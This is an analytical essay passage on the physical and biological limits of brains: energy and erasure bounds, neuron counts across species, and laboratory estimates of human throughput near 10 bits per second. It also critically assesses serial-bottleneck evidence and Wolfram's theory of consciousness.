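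The physical limit of 7 × 10^21 is in bit erasures per second, while Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 for the brain is in FLOP per second, so their ratio of seven million overstates how far brains operate below the limit. An ordinary FLOP erases many bits. When a circuit multiplies two 8-bit numbers and keeps only an 8-bit result, it erases at least 8 bits, and the intermediate steps in an efficient circuit of the current type bring the total to about 512. An ideal machine with the brain's energy and temperature could do about 1.3 × 10^19 such multiplications a second. That is 13,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate, or between 130 and 1.3 million times across his whole range.

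Even this comparison assumes that brains do something like ordinary arithmetic. Charles Bennett, a colleague of Landauer's at IBM, showed in 1973 that any computation can in principle run reversibly, with nearly no erasure, so a limit on erasures is not strictly a limit on computation. For example, a circuit that adds two numbers and outputs the sum along with one of them loses nothing, because subtraction recovers the other. Carlsmith compares the problem to estimating how many bricks a new bridge needs from the mortar in an old one. If every brick takes a pound of mortar and the old bridge contains 100,000 pounds, 100,000 bricks will be enough provided that the old bridge is made of brick, but the amount of mortar is very little help if it is made of steel.

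Two physicists whom Carlsmith consulted, Jared Kaplan and Jess Riedel, seemed to expect a useful operation in the brain to erase at least one bit on average. Riedel reasoned that an animal deciding which way to dodge a flying rock has to extract one simple answer from trillions of photons. Paul Christiano, another adviser, objected that if evolution had found a way to compute reversibly, brains might have relied on it from the start. Carlsmith sides with the physicists but does not treat their arguments as proof.

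Physical limits don't show that anyone can build a machine that approaches them. Around 2020, chips used between 100,000 and a million times Landauer's minimum energy for each bit they erased, and engineers expected progress to stall well before reaching that minimum. If the estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second for the brain is right, brains still use less energy than chips for the same amount of computation. Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022, reaches about 10^15 operations per second at reduced precision but draws about 700 watts, 35 times as much as a brain.

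A machine doesn't have to run on the brain's 20 watts. A computing centre that draws 20 megawatts uses as much power as a million brains. In 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku performed about 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second, more than the top of Carlsmith's main range. That speed didn't make Fugaku a mind because, as Carlsmith says, a computer would also need enough memory, fast enough connections between its parts and the right software, which may be very hard to create.

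### Speed

A typical neuron fires less than once a second on Carlsmith's figures, while the V100's clock ticks a billion times a second. Signals also travel much faster in electronics. According to Hofman's *Evolution of the human brain* (2014), the fastest fibres take 1 to 5 milliseconds to carry a signal across the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. A signal on a circuit board moves at about half the speed of light, so it covers 15 centimetres, roughly the length of a brain, in a nanosecond.

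These ratios do not mean that a machine would think a million or a billion times faster. A single spike can reach thousands of synapses, and billions of neurons work at once, whereas one tick of a processor's clock may change very little. Groups of neurons can also register timing more precisely than the length of a single spike would suggest. Owls detect differences of less than 10 microseconds between a sound's arrival at each ear, although each spike lasts about a millisecond.

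Signal speed affects how large a mind can be before communication between its parts becomes too slow. A signal takes 1 to 5 milliseconds to cross the neocortex. In that time, an electronic signal at half the speed of light travels 150 to 750 kilometres, so a machine the size of a country could exchange signals between its ends as quickly as a brain does. Switching equipment adds delays that reduce this distance, but the machine could still be far larger than a brain.

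### Why neurons may be near their own limit

In 1998 Simon Laughlin and colleagues measured how much energy the blowfly's eye uses to transmit information. Cells get their energy by splitting molecules of ATP, each of which releases about 8 × 10^-20 joules. Sending one bit across a chemical synapse took about 10,000 of these molecules, and sending it as an electrical signal within a cell took one million to ten million. Even the synapse used about 270,000 times Landauer's minimum, which is in the same range as the computer chips of 2020. The comparison is loose because Landauer's minimum applies to erasing a bit, not sending one. Still, neurons seem to be far from the thermodynamic limit, and if they are near any limit, it is one set by their parts.

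The critical parts are ion channels, proteins that open and close pores in a neuron's membrane to let charged atoms through. They are so small that random heat motion flips them open and shut. Stiffer proteins would resist this but take more energy to operate, so neurons get a reliable signal by using many channels at once.

Ion channels sometimes open by accident, which becomes a problem as axons, the fibres that carry spikes from one neuron to others, get thinner and have fewer channels. Laughlin and colleagues calculated that at a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometres, a single accidental opening can set off a spike. Laughlin told Scientific American, in *The Physical Limits to Genius*, that axons in the cortex are close to this limit. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already produce about six false spikes a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than a hundred.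 Evolution therefore can't fit many more neurons into a skull just by making axons thinner.

Thicker axons carry signals faster but use more energy and space. In an axon without insulation, speed grows roughly with the square root of width, while energy use grows in proportion to width. Doubling the speed therefore takes about four times the width, four times the energy and sixteen times the space. Fatty insulation called myelin gives more speed for the same energy, and larger brains use more of it, but it also takes up space.

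The number of connections is a further difficulty, because linking each of U units to every other takes U × (U − 1) lines. A thousand units need 999,000 lines, and two thousand need almost four million. Brains avoid this by connecting mostly neighbours and adding a few long-distance links. Hofman estimates that each small module of human cortex connects to about a thousand others, which is enough for a signal to travel between any two modules in about two steps.

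White matter, which consists of long-range axons, grows faster with brain size than grey matter, which contains the cell bodies and local connections. Across monkeys, apes and humans, Hofman finds that white matter grows as the 1.24 power of brain volume and grey matter almost in proportion to it. When a brain doubles in volume, its white matter increases by a factor of about 2.4 and its grey matter by about 2. White matter makes up 9% of a pygmy marmoset's brain and about 35% of a human's. It would make up about half of a 3,000 cm³ primate brain.

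Larger brains have more specialised areas and differ more between their left and right sides, features that scientists used to regard as signs of intelligence. Mark Changizi, a theoretical neurobiologist, argues that these features may only compensate for the wiring problem, since an area that does most of its work locally needs fewer long connections. If he is right, some of the architecture that distinguishes large brains adds no ability of its own.

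### Hofman's largest useful brain

Hofman extends these growth curves to sizes that no primate has reached. He subtracts the predicted volume of the neocortex from that of the whole brain to find the volume left for everything else, including the cerebellum and brain stem. This remainder peaks at 366 cm³ when the brain reaches about 3,575 cm³, then shrinks. At about 8,750 cm³, the whole brain would be neocortex. He concludes that a primate brain reaches its maximum processing capacity at about 3,500 cm³, two to three times the size of ours, and that further growth would make it less efficient.

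Hofman's calculation measures volume, so he has to assume that processing peaks where volume does. The remainder is a small difference between two large numbers. At the peak, the neocortex would fill about 3,200 cm³, so overestimating that volume by 3% would understate the remainder by about a quarter. Two other models that Hofman describes support a limit of roughly the same size. John Prothero and John Sundsten modelled the openings through which fibres enter the folds of the cortex and found that the total area of these openings peaks in a brain of 2,800 cm³. Peter Cochrane and colleagues modelled the trade-off between connections and signal speed. They estimated that the best brain size is about twice the present one and that human brains perform 20–30% below the best level.

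Human brains are not the best possible in any of these models, even among brains of the same design. On Cochrane's figures, the best brain of our type would process roughly 25–43% more than ours. That modest gain is far short of what Wolfram imagines for a brain with 100 trillion neurons. Such a brain, if built from human tissue, would need a thousand times the volume of ours, well over a cubic metre, and about 20 kilowatts of power.

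Hofman assumes that the brain's design stays constant but doesn't rule out new structures. Heat and energy supply would probably not limit a brain's size until it was at least ten times larger than ours. Laughlin doubts that brain function has a hard limit comparable to the speed of light. He expects diminishing returns, telling Scientific American that "it becomes less and less worthwhile the more you invest in it".

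All of these are limits on neural tissue. A post called *The limits of intelligence* points out that the Scientific American article concerns how clever an organism could have evolved to be, not how clever a machine made of other materials might be. Transistors have noise problems too. When the article appeared, engineers worried that below 10 nanometres a single stray boron atom could make a transistor unreliable. But engineers can change the material or start again with a new design, and they have since made transistors that need little boron in the critical region. Evolution has to modify existing animals. So even if neurons could hardly be improved, much better minds than ours might still be possible.

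### Counting neurons

Comparisons between species might show what happens when brains of a similar type get bigger. Brain weight is a poor guide to intelligence. A cow's brain is more than a hundred times as big as a mouse's, but cows don't seem any cleverer. For much of the twentieth century, biologists instead used the ratio of an animal's brain size to the size expected for its body. Humans score 7.5 on this measure, bottlenose dolphins 5.3 and oxen 0.5. But an animal can have a high ratio because its body is small, and it is not obvious why a small body would improve thinking.

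Suzana Herculano-Houzel, a Brazilian neuroscientist, developed a more direct measure. She dissolves brain tissue into a uniform suspension and counts the cell nuclei in samples. She found that primates fit unusually many neurons into a given mass of brain. A primate brain with twice the mass of another primate's has about twice as many neurons, whereas a rodent brain of twice the mass has only about 60% more. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons in 1.4 kilograms. According to Scientific American, a rodent with that many neurons would need a 45-kilogram brain.

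Great apes have 20 to 40 billion neurons, fewer than humans, and Herculano-Houzel attributes the difference to diet. Apes spend up to eight hours a day finding enough food to support a large body and a brain that uses about 9% of their energy. Human brains use 20%, which she thinks our ancestors could sustain only because they learned to cook. On this account, food supply limited the size of ape brains, and the human number of neurons reflects how many a primate that cooks could feed. There is no sign that a general law of cognition set that number.

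Comparing elephants with humans is one way to test whether the total number of neurons is what matters for cognition. Elephant brains weigh 4 to 5 kilograms, according to *Econeurobiology and brain development in children*. In 2014 Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human number. About 98% of them were in the cerebellum, which coordinates movement, and only 5.6 billion were in the cerebral cortex, compared with about 16 billion in the human cortex. This fits the idea that cortical neurons matter most. The cerebellum normally holds about 80% of human neurons, yet Carlsmith mentions reports of people born without one whose intelligence is only mildly affected, which also fits the idea. Other researchers dispute some of those reports.

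Pilot whales fit less well. Also in 2014, Heidi Mortensen and colleagues counted cells in thin slices of the long-finned pilot whale's neocortex and scaled up to an estimate of about 37 billion neurons, nearly twice the roughly 20 billion that similar methods give for people. Herculano-Houzel expected far fewer, based on how neuron numbers grow in the whales' relatives on land. If the higher count is right, at least one animal has more neocortical neurons than we do. Nobody has shown that it reasons better than we do or has a language like ours, but there is also no good way to test a whale's reasoning.

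Gerhard Roth, a neurobiologist at Bremen, argues that the number of cortical neurons predicts intelligence only when combined with how fast they exchange signals. Elephant neurons are about six times larger than ours and further apart, so signals take longer to travel between them. A similar explanation might apply to whales. The explanation is physically plausible, but each extra factor makes the theory easier to fit to a handful of intelligent species.

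### The cat

Wolfram bases his suggested threshold for language on a comparison between cats, which he says have "100 million or so" neurons, and people, who he says have about 100 billion. His figure for cats is too low. A 2017 study by Débora Jardim-Messeder, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted about 250 million neurons in the cat's cortex alone, according to Great Pet Care, a website for pet owners. The whole brain has more, because the cerebellum contains most of a typical mammal's neurons. People have about 64 times as many cortical neurons as cats, compared with the thousandfold difference in Wolfram's figures.

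A threshold could still lie between 250 million and 16 billion cortical neurons after the correction, but cats and people also differ in many other ways. The same study found that brown bears have about as many cortical neurons as cats, in a cortex ten times larger, and that dogs have 400 to 600 million. Raccoons have almost twice as many as cats in a cortex of about the same size, according to a separate article in Scientific American. None of these animals has compositional language, so any threshold would have to be above their counts. The pilot whale, if Mortensen's count is right, suggests that passing the threshold would not be enough for such language.

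### Larger brains among people

Comparing people is cleaner than comparing species, because human brains share a design. In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies covering more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence-test scores. In 2019 Gideon Nave and colleagues found a correlation of 0.19 in 13,608 people from the UK Biobank, a large medical database, using an analysis they had registered in advance.

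A correlation of 0.24 means that brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores. Someone whose brain is larger than about 84% of other people's would be expected to score three to four IQ points above average. This small effect is probably real, since it appears in a large preregistered study. But the correlation may overstate how much the extra tissue contributes, because good nutrition or health in childhood could increase both brain size and test scores.

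How the parts of a brain communicate may matter as much as its size. Edward Bullmore and colleagues found that, among 29 people, working memory was best in those whose brain areas communicated most directly and quickly. In other research that Scientific American describes, Emiliano Santarnecchi and colleagues found that people with shorter paths between brain areas tended to have higher IQs. Bullmore's sample was small and both results are correlations, but they fit the physical models, in which longer connections offset part of the benefit of a larger brain.

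Carlsmith cites a study of 71 patients who had one cerebral hemisphere removed or disconnected to stop severe seizures. Of the 53 whose IQ the researchers could compare before and after surgery, 34 had a change of less than 15 points. Losing a hemisphere can therefore leave test performance roughly the same. This doesn't mean that half a brain is as good as a whole one, because the diseased half may have contributed little beforehand.

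### Ayumu

A smaller brain can also match a larger one at a particular task. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa of Kyoto University tested chimpanzees that had learned the order of the numerals 1 to 9. Five numerals appeared at random positions on a touchscreen, and white squares then covered them. The chimpanzee had to touch the squares in ascending order of the hidden numerals, which random guessing would achieve once in 120 attempts on average.

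When the numerals stayed visible for 650 milliseconds, a young chimpanzee called Ayumu and a group of university students both got about 80% of trials right. At 210 milliseconds, too short to look around the screen, Ayumu still got about 80% right, but the students fell to about 40%. Press reports treated this as proof that chimpanzees have better working memory than people. Matsuzawa suggested that our ancestors might have lost this kind of memory as they gained language.

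The comparison was seriously flawed because Ayumu had practised far more than the students. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns gave two people extensive practice, after which both matched Ayumu's accuracy at 210 milliseconds. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson reported in 2010 that two trained students had exceeded it. The evidence therefore doesn't show that chimpanzees are better at the task. Ayumu's performance is still remarkable, since a chimpanzee's brain weighs about 420 grams and a human's about 1,350. This threefold difference in size gave people no clear advantage on this task, although it accompanies an enormous advantage in language and mathematics.

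### What no living brain can test

Humans differ from chimpanzees in many ways besides brain size, including speech, a long childhood, schools, writing and thousands of years of accumulated knowledge. The human braincase tripled in about three million years, but *Messing with the mind*, a paper on brain augmentation, points out that bodies grew as well and that it is still hard to identify what in the brain's biology produced complex human behaviour. Another tripling would give a brain of roughly 4 kilograms, past Hofman's peak. Comparing apes with humans cannot show what such a brain would do, because no one has observed a brain of human design above the human size range. Elephants and some whales have larger brains, but those brains are built differently, and the animals have not been shown to reason better than humans.

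The brains that biologists compare also vary much more in size than in overall design. Roth sees the same basic arrangement in the circuits that bees, octopuses, crows and mammals use for vision, smell, navigation and memory. Comparisons among these animals are therefore relevant to the larger brains that Wolfram imagines, but not to his differently designed minds.

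## Laboratory measurements of the human bottleneck

Wolfram inferred a narrow stream of decisions by counting sensors and muscles. Since the 1950s psychologists have measured the stream more directly, by timing people at tasks and converting their performance into bits per second. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), a review of these measurements in *Neuron* by the Caltech neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, estimates human throughput, the information that a person turns into distinguishable actions or reports, at about 10 bits per second. It estimates that the senses gather about a billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister ran no experiments for the review. They searched decades of studies, popular articles and Guinness World Records for activities that someone had timed, according to Neith's article in Caltech's magazine, *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*.

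### Counting the information in behaviour

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. Twenty such answers can pick out one item from about a million (2^20), which is why Twenty Questions works. If a player can think of any one of a million things within a few seconds, they are thinking at 10 bits per second or less.

Measuring behaviour is harder because someone has to decide which differences between actions count. A typist might strike a key after 91 milliseconds or after 92. If every such difference counted, the total would keep growing as the measurements got finer. Zheng and Meister therefore consider only tasks with a clear standard of success, and count only the differences that affect success. In symbols, the information is

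I = H(A) − H(A|C)

where H(A) is an observer's uncertainty about the person's next action, and H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the context C, meaning the task and everything the person has done so far. For a typist who makes no mistakes, the second term is zero, since the manuscript determines every keystroke.

An advanced typist types 120 words per minute, so the calculation is

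2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

The figure of 1 bit per character is low because English is predictable. A reader who has seen most of a word can usually guess the next letter, so that letter adds little information. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, arrived at about this value in 1951. The typing speed is that of an expert. The New York Times (2024) reports that 168,000 volunteers in a Finnish study averaged 51 words per minute, or about 4 bits per second.

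Slow fingers may limit typing speed, so Zheng and Meister separate perception from movement by looking at blindfolded speedcubing, in which people inspect a scrambled Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and solve it from memory. Tommy Cherry set a record of 12.78 seconds in 2023, of which he spent about 5.5 seconds on inspection. A cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 possible arrangements, or roughly 2^65, so he had to take in about 65 bits during inspection, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. Cubers also tend to split their time about equally between looking and moving, which suggests that the hands are not much slower than the eyes.

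The other activities in the review give rates between about 5 and 50:

| Activity | Bits per second | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes |
| Pressing the key that matches a lamp | about 5 | Choices among up to ten equally likely lamps |
| Typing English | 10 | 10 characters per second |
| Moving the hand between targets | 10–12 | Short bursts by practised people |
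| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds |
| Listening to a talk in English | about 13 | 160 words per minute |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds |
| Reading English | 28–45 | 7–9 letters per glance of 200–250 milliseconds |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 | Syllables per second × information per syllable |
| Recognising drawings of objects | 30–50 | Usually two objects in half a second |

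"About 10" is therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate. People manage a few bits to a few tens of bits per second, and never reach a hundred in any of these activities. Some of the variation comes from how the bits are counted. Estimates for speech are 13 or 39 bits per second, depending on how much of its predictability is subtracted, and Zheng and Meister say that the higher figure leaves much of it in. The rate for recognising objects looks high partly because the estimate covers only half a second and treats each object as a choice among a thousand nouns, which is worth about 10 bits.

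The estimates for video games are even rougher. A professional StarCraft player can perform 1,000 actions per minute at the height of a battle. At a generous 1 bit per action, that is 16.7 bits per second, but the review's table lists 10. The preprint gives about 7 bits per second for Tetris, but its own assumptions (up to 36 equally likely placements for a piece, and three to four pieces per second) give about 16 to 21. These discrepancies matter little for an order of magnitude, but they make it hard to regard 10 bits per second as a fixed human limit.

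### The rate at the senses

On the sensory side, Zheng and Meister start with the cones, the receptors in the eye that people rely on for almost all everyday vision. A cone's voltage varies over about 100 millivolts, with random fluctuations of about 1 millivolt, so it can signal about 100 different levels. It responds to changes up to about 20 times per second. A standard formula for noisy channels then gives a capacity of

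20 × log₂(100²) ≈ 270 bits per second.

One eye has about 6 million cones, which could carry about 1.6 billion bits per second. Dividing this by the human throughput of about 10 bits per second gives about 10^8, which Zheng and Meister call the *sifting number*. In The Transmitter's *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'*, Meister says that psychologists' usual explanations of attention address factor-of-two effects, which are negligible beside a factor of 100 million.

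Part of the reduction happens before the signal leaves the eye. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If strong stimulation makes each of them fire 50 times per second, at about 2 bits per spike, the nerve carries 100 million bits per second, at least ten times less than the cones do. Recordings of the guinea pig's retina give a lower estimate. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports that they gave about 875,000 bits per second for the whole retina, which scales up to about 10 million for the human eye.

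Zheng and Meister also count the two quantities in the 10^8 ratio differently. For typing, they subtract the predictability of English, which reduces each letter from a possible 4.7 bits to about 1. For the cones, they don't subtract the predictability of images, although neighbouring cones usually receive similar light. The 1.6 billion bits are what the cones could carry if each received an independent signal, and ordinary scenes contain far less information. Using the guinea pig estimate for the eye and 40 bits per second for behaviour gives a ratio of about 250,000, which is still an enormous reduction but hundreds of times smaller than 10^8.

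### Posture, spelling and unconscious learning

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected in The New York Times that the estimate omits the unconscious signals that let people stand, walk and recover from a trip. Including these, he said, would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He accepted the figure for conscious tasks and memories, where he found the argument "pretty airtight". Xie and Alanwar summarise a later Comment in which he and Andrew Pruszynski argue that deliberate thought seems subject to the limit, but that movements people control unconsciously are not. They say this unconscious control uses most neurons and accounts for most of a person's throughput. The claim about neurons is plausible because the cerebellum contains a large share of them.

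Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants and so has a commercial interest in the debate, estimates the information rate of posture at about 465 bits per second. It counts 14 groups of joints, allows each of them 10 positions (about 3.3 bits) and samples them 10 times per second. The calculation wrongly treats every joint as independent and every posture as unrelated to the one a tenth of a second earlier, which inflates the total, but joints can also take far more than 10 positions. It shows that posture could carry hundreds of bits per second, but a proper measurement would have to determine which differences in posture keep a person upright.

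Zheng and Meister exclude yawns and eyeblinks as too predictable to matter. They also cite experiments from the 1950s and 1960s in which people moved their arms rapidly between targets and reached only 10 to 12 bits per second. But those movements were deliberate, so the experiments don't answer Sauerbrei's objection. Meister told Neith that the estimate covers mostly conscious activities, which Neith calls a crucial caveat. Yet the review's summary gives 10 bits per second as a person's "overall information throughput". That is too broad, since catching oneself after a stumble is also a distinguishable action. The figure is better supported as a rate for deliberate tasks.

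*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) suggests that the rest of the body's activity may need so little from this channel because much of the complexity of behaviour can come from the structure of the body, lower-level neural control and sensory feedback. Someone crossing a room chooses among a few destinations, and the spinal cord, the cerebellum and the springiness of the legs handle most of the walking. If so, a mind can control a very complicated body while making few decisions per second.

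A second objection concerns how much information each English letter carries. *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits* gives a normal range of 1.0 to 1.5 bits per letter, and 4.7 for a text in which all 26 letters are equally likely. At 1.5 bits per letter, the typist reaches 15 bits per second. At 4.7 it would be 47, but that overstates the rate because English is partly predictable. Zheng and Meister note that expert typists slow down sharply when copying random characters, so typists seem to rely on that predictability. Even the highest value would change the ratio by less than a factor of five.

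The objection about unconscious processing has two versions. The first is that the brain processes far more than 10 bits per second without a person's awareness. Zheng and Meister agree, since the visual system has to process its input before the brain can select from it. The second is that this hidden processing has lasting effects, so people learn from their senses much faster than they can report. Zheng and Meister respond by citing experiments with kittens raised among vertical stripes. Because the kittens could tilt their heads, they saw orientations spanning about 40 of the possible 180 degrees. A brain that perfectly absorbed this change would have learned log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. Learning other general features of natural images takes similarly few bits, because those features are roughly the same in every part of the visual field.

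The kitten experiments show that one kind of unconscious learning needs very little information, but they provide less evidence about learning what thousands of particular faces, objects and places look like. A person who took in 10 bits per second, day and night, for 100 years would acquire about 3 × 10^10 bits, or just under 4 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister treat this as roughly an upper bound on how much a person can learn from experience. By contrast, Xie and Alanwar cite a calculation by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that a four-year-old has already received about 10^15 bytes through the eyes. Neither figure measures how much a person retains. Meister told Neith that rapid unconscious learning is possible in principle but that he knows of no proven case.

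All of these rates measure access, not how much a person experiences.

### Explaining one thing at a time

Zheng and Meister divide the brain by function. The *outer brain* consists of the parts close to the senses and muscles, where millions of signals travel in parallel. The *inner brain* receives the few bits that matter at the moment and combines them with goals and memories to choose an action. Information probably passes from one to the other in several steps. One step may occur in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure whose upper layers contain a detailed map of the visual scene and whose lower layers represent possible targets for eye or head movements.

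It is easier to explain why the outer brain needs so many neurons than why the prefrontal cortex does. The primary visual cortex has about a billion neurons, arranged in some 10,000 modules that each analyse a small patch of the scene. The prefrontal cortex, which helps to plan and choose actions, also has about a billion. Yet one realistic simulation of a simple decision needed only 2,000 neurons, and a fruit fly manages flight, courtship and fighting with fewer than 200,000. Zheng and Meister calculate that the human prefrontal cortex has enough neurons for 5,000 fly brains, and ask why it can't handle even a few tasks at once.

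Poor components don't seem to explain the bottleneck. A single cortical neuron can transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as a whole person does when typing. Neurons are noisy, but the firing of a single neuron deep in a monkey's cortex can distinguish two visual stimuli as precisely as the monkey can. The brain also doesn't seem to keep many spare copies of neurons in case some fail. For example, a small stroke in the visual cortex can leave a person blind in part of the visual field.

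Psychologists often say that tasks compete for a limited central resource. This explains little until someone identifies the resource, and Zheng and Meister found no convincing candidate. They are more interested in an evolutionary explanation like Wolfram's, in which brains arose to steer moving animals. They add that human thought may have inherited this design and may work like navigation among ideas.

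The evolutionary explanation accounts better for why people make one final decision at a time than for why they follow one line of thought at a time. A chess player makes one move at a time but would gain a huge advantage from evaluating a hundred possible moves at once, and even grandmasters consider them one by one. Likewise, a listener at a party could use the gossip from every conversation but can follow only one. Zheng and Meister acknowledge that evolutionary history also doesn't explain how the brain's circuits enforce the limit.

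Their own suggestion, which they call very speculative, is that the neurons of the inner brain may be there to reroute information several times per second. Making tea involves 45 brief subtasks, and a driver looks back and forth between the road, the mirrors and the speedometer. Each glance requires a different selection from the senses and a different response. Laboratory tasks that repeat the same two choices would never reveal this rerouting. Meister and his colleague Ueli Rutishauser plan to record from neurons in the frontal cortex of epilepsy patients, who already have electrodes there for medical reasons, while the patients drive a simulated car.

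If the problem is routing, then the limit lies, as Wolfram describes it, in the brain's architecture rather than its number of neurons. Serial thought would still explain only part of the reduction. Meister told Scientific American that the discrepancy would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel at 10 bits per second each. On his figures, the ratio would fall from 10^8 to 10^5.

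### The psychological refractory period

Zheng and Meister's main experimental evidence for serial thought is the *psychological refractory period*, a delay in responding to the second of two signals that come in quick succession. In a typical experiment, a person hears a tone and says whether it is high or low, and shortly afterwards sees a letter and presses the matching key. When the letter comes a second after the tone, the person responds to it at normal speed. As the interval shrinks, the response takes longer.

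Harold Pashler reviewed this research in *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks* (1994). He argued that people can perceive one signal while working on another, and can carry out one response while preparing another, but can usually choose only one response at a time. Suppose that, for each signal, perceiving takes 100 milliseconds, choosing takes 200 and moving takes 100. Each task alone takes 400 milliseconds. If the letter appears 50 milliseconds after the tone, then:

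1. The person is choosing a response to the tone from 100 to 300 milliseconds.
2. The person has perceived the letter by 150 milliseconds but can't start choosing a response to it until 300.
3. The choice ends at 500 and the movement at 600, which is 550 milliseconds after the letter appeared. The wait has added 150.

This model makes a prediction that the theory of a general shortage of mental energy does not. If the letter is faint and takes 50 milliseconds longer to perceive, the person still perceives it by 200 milliseconds, before the choosing stage is free, so the response comes no later. But if the rule linking letters to keys is harder and the choice takes 50 milliseconds longer, the response comes 50 milliseconds later. Pashler and others found roughly this pattern. The delay also occurs when one response is spoken and the other manual, so competition between the hands can't be the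 whole cause.

The refractory period helps explain why people can't double their throughput by doing two tasks at once, but not why a single choice takes so long. It may also be one of several bottlenecks. *Artificial Stupidity* lists it alongside the attentional blink, in which people often miss the second of two items flashed in quick succession, and the small capacity of visual short-term memory. If these have different causes, removing one would leave the others in place.

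### What training changes

In most experiments on the refractory period, the instructions stress the first task, so people might delay the second response because they think they should. Eric Schumacher and colleagues tested this possibility in *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance* (2001). In their basic experiment, people pressed one of three keys to show where a circle had appeared and said one of three words to identify the pitch of a tone. The circle and tone came at the same moment, and the instructions gave both tasks equal priority. After five practice sessions, at least some people did both tasks together almost as fast as either one alone. Further experiments showed that how much the tasks interfered also depended on instructions about priority and on whether people preferred a cautious or a daring approach.

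The result shows that practice can almost eliminate the delay, but the two choices may still happen one after the other. If practice cuts each choice to 50 milliseconds, and people take longer to perceive the tone than the circle, the choice about the circle will be over before the choice about the tone is due to start, so neither has to wait. Eric Ruthruff and colleagues called this a *latent* bottleneck in 2003. Two years later, John Anderson, Niels Taatgen and Michael Byrne showed that a computer model with a strictly serial central stage could reproduce near-perfect time-sharing in a similar experiment.

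In *Training Improves Multitasking Performance by Increasing the Speed of Information Processing in Human Prefrontal Cortex* (2009), Paul Dux and colleagues looked in the brain for the cause of the improvement. They trained seven people for two weeks on a pair of tasks, one with pictures and key presses and one with sounds and spoken syllables, and scanned their brains three times along the way. They considered three explanations: practised tasks might bypass the prefrontal cortex, come to use separate groups of neurons within it, or be processed faster by the same region. The scans supported the third. The region still responded to both tasks after training, but it seemed to finish processing each one sooner, so the second was delayed less.

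The sample of seven people was small, and the researchers had to infer differences of a fraction of a second from scans of blood-flow changes that unfold over seconds. A later study of 100 people, published by Kelly Garner and Dux in 2015, found evidence for separation. Training helped most in people whose brain activity for the two tasks became more distinct. This would make sense if tasks interfere because they share circuits, an idea also explored in artificial networks. Training may both speed up the shared stage and reduce how much the tasks share.

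The evidence best fits a bottleneck stage that normally handles one choice at a time, becomes much faster with practice, and may partly divide when the same two tasks recur often enough. The delay isn't fixed, since practice can nearly eliminate it for some pairs of tasks. Cautious scheduling adds to the delay but doesn't fully explain it, because the people in Schumacher's experiment needed practice before they could do both tasks together at nearly full speed, even though nobody had told them to put one task first. Very fast switching could look just like doing both tasks at once, even to the person doing them.

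None of these experiments shows that training can raise throughput above the usual range. A choice among three responses carries at most 1.6 bits, so Schumacher's two tasks together required about 3.2 bits. Someone who completed both in half a second would reach about 6 bits per second, which is below an expert typist's rate. The tasks were also the same every time, whereas following two unfamiliar arguments at once would require constant new choices.

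## Theories that derive conscious experience from limited capacity

Laboratory tasks show that people make deliberate choices slowly and mostly one at a time. In *What Is Consciousness?* (2021), Wolfram treats this kind of narrowing as the essence of consciousness. He calls consciousness a "step down" from general computation because it depends on simplifying what goes on in the world and in the brain. He had long assumed that consciousness, like intelligence, was just sophisticated computation.

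### Wolfram's step down

His model for the simplification is a gas. Nobody could follow every molecule of the air in a room, but people don't need to. They treat countless arrangements of molecules as the same and notice only properties such as temperature and pressure, which are much easier to track. Wolfram's argument about consciousness extends this idea roughly as follows:

1. Billions of neurons work in parallel, and so do the processes in the world around them. Much of this activity is computationally irreducible.
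2. A mind with limited computing power cannot follow all of it, so it can form a coherent view only by using pockets of reducibility.
3. Human brains do this by trying to "integrate and sequentialize" everything. They bring the data from the senses together and process it with one thread of attention.
4. The resulting coherent thread of experience is what people call consciousness.

For the third step, Wolfram relies on general observations. The brain handles the early stages of vision in parallel, but processing seems more sequential the closer it gets to thought and speech. He also writes that doctors normally detect a loss of consciousness from failures of integration and attention, but he cites no studies. Doctors usually check whether a patient opens their eyes, speaks and moves when asked, which are signs of wakefulness and access.

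He adds that a single thread is possible only for minds of a suitable size and speed. Light from objects tens of metres away arrives within tens of nanoseconds, while brains take milliseconds to process it, so a person can treat everything in view as happening at the same moment. A planet-sized brain running at our speed could not do this, and its parts would be out of step. Wolfram also claims that any limited observer with a coherent view must perceive the laws of relativity and quantum mechanics. Unlike his account of the brain, that claim depends on his Physics Project, an attempt to derive physics from simple computational rules, which most physicists have not accepted.

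The weak point is the fourth step, where Wolfram generalises the word "consciousness" to mean forming a coherent sequence. As in his 2025 essay, he gives no reason why forming one should feel like anything. The fact that a body needs one action at a time supports only the third step.

Deep Blue shows that explaining why a system makes one decision at a time is different from explaining experience. It used hundreds of chips in parallel to examine about 200 million chess positions per second, and reduced all this work to one move at a time. The rules of chess fully explain why it made only one move at a time, but they give us no reason to think there was something it was like to be Deep Blue. Wolfram could reply that Deep Blue never formed a coherent picture of the world, but then the picture would explain experience, rather than the single stream of decisions.

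A single thread of experience can also contain a lot at each moment. Someone at a concert sees the stage, hears the band and feels the seat all at once. We can't infer how much each moment contains from the fact that the moments come in sequence.

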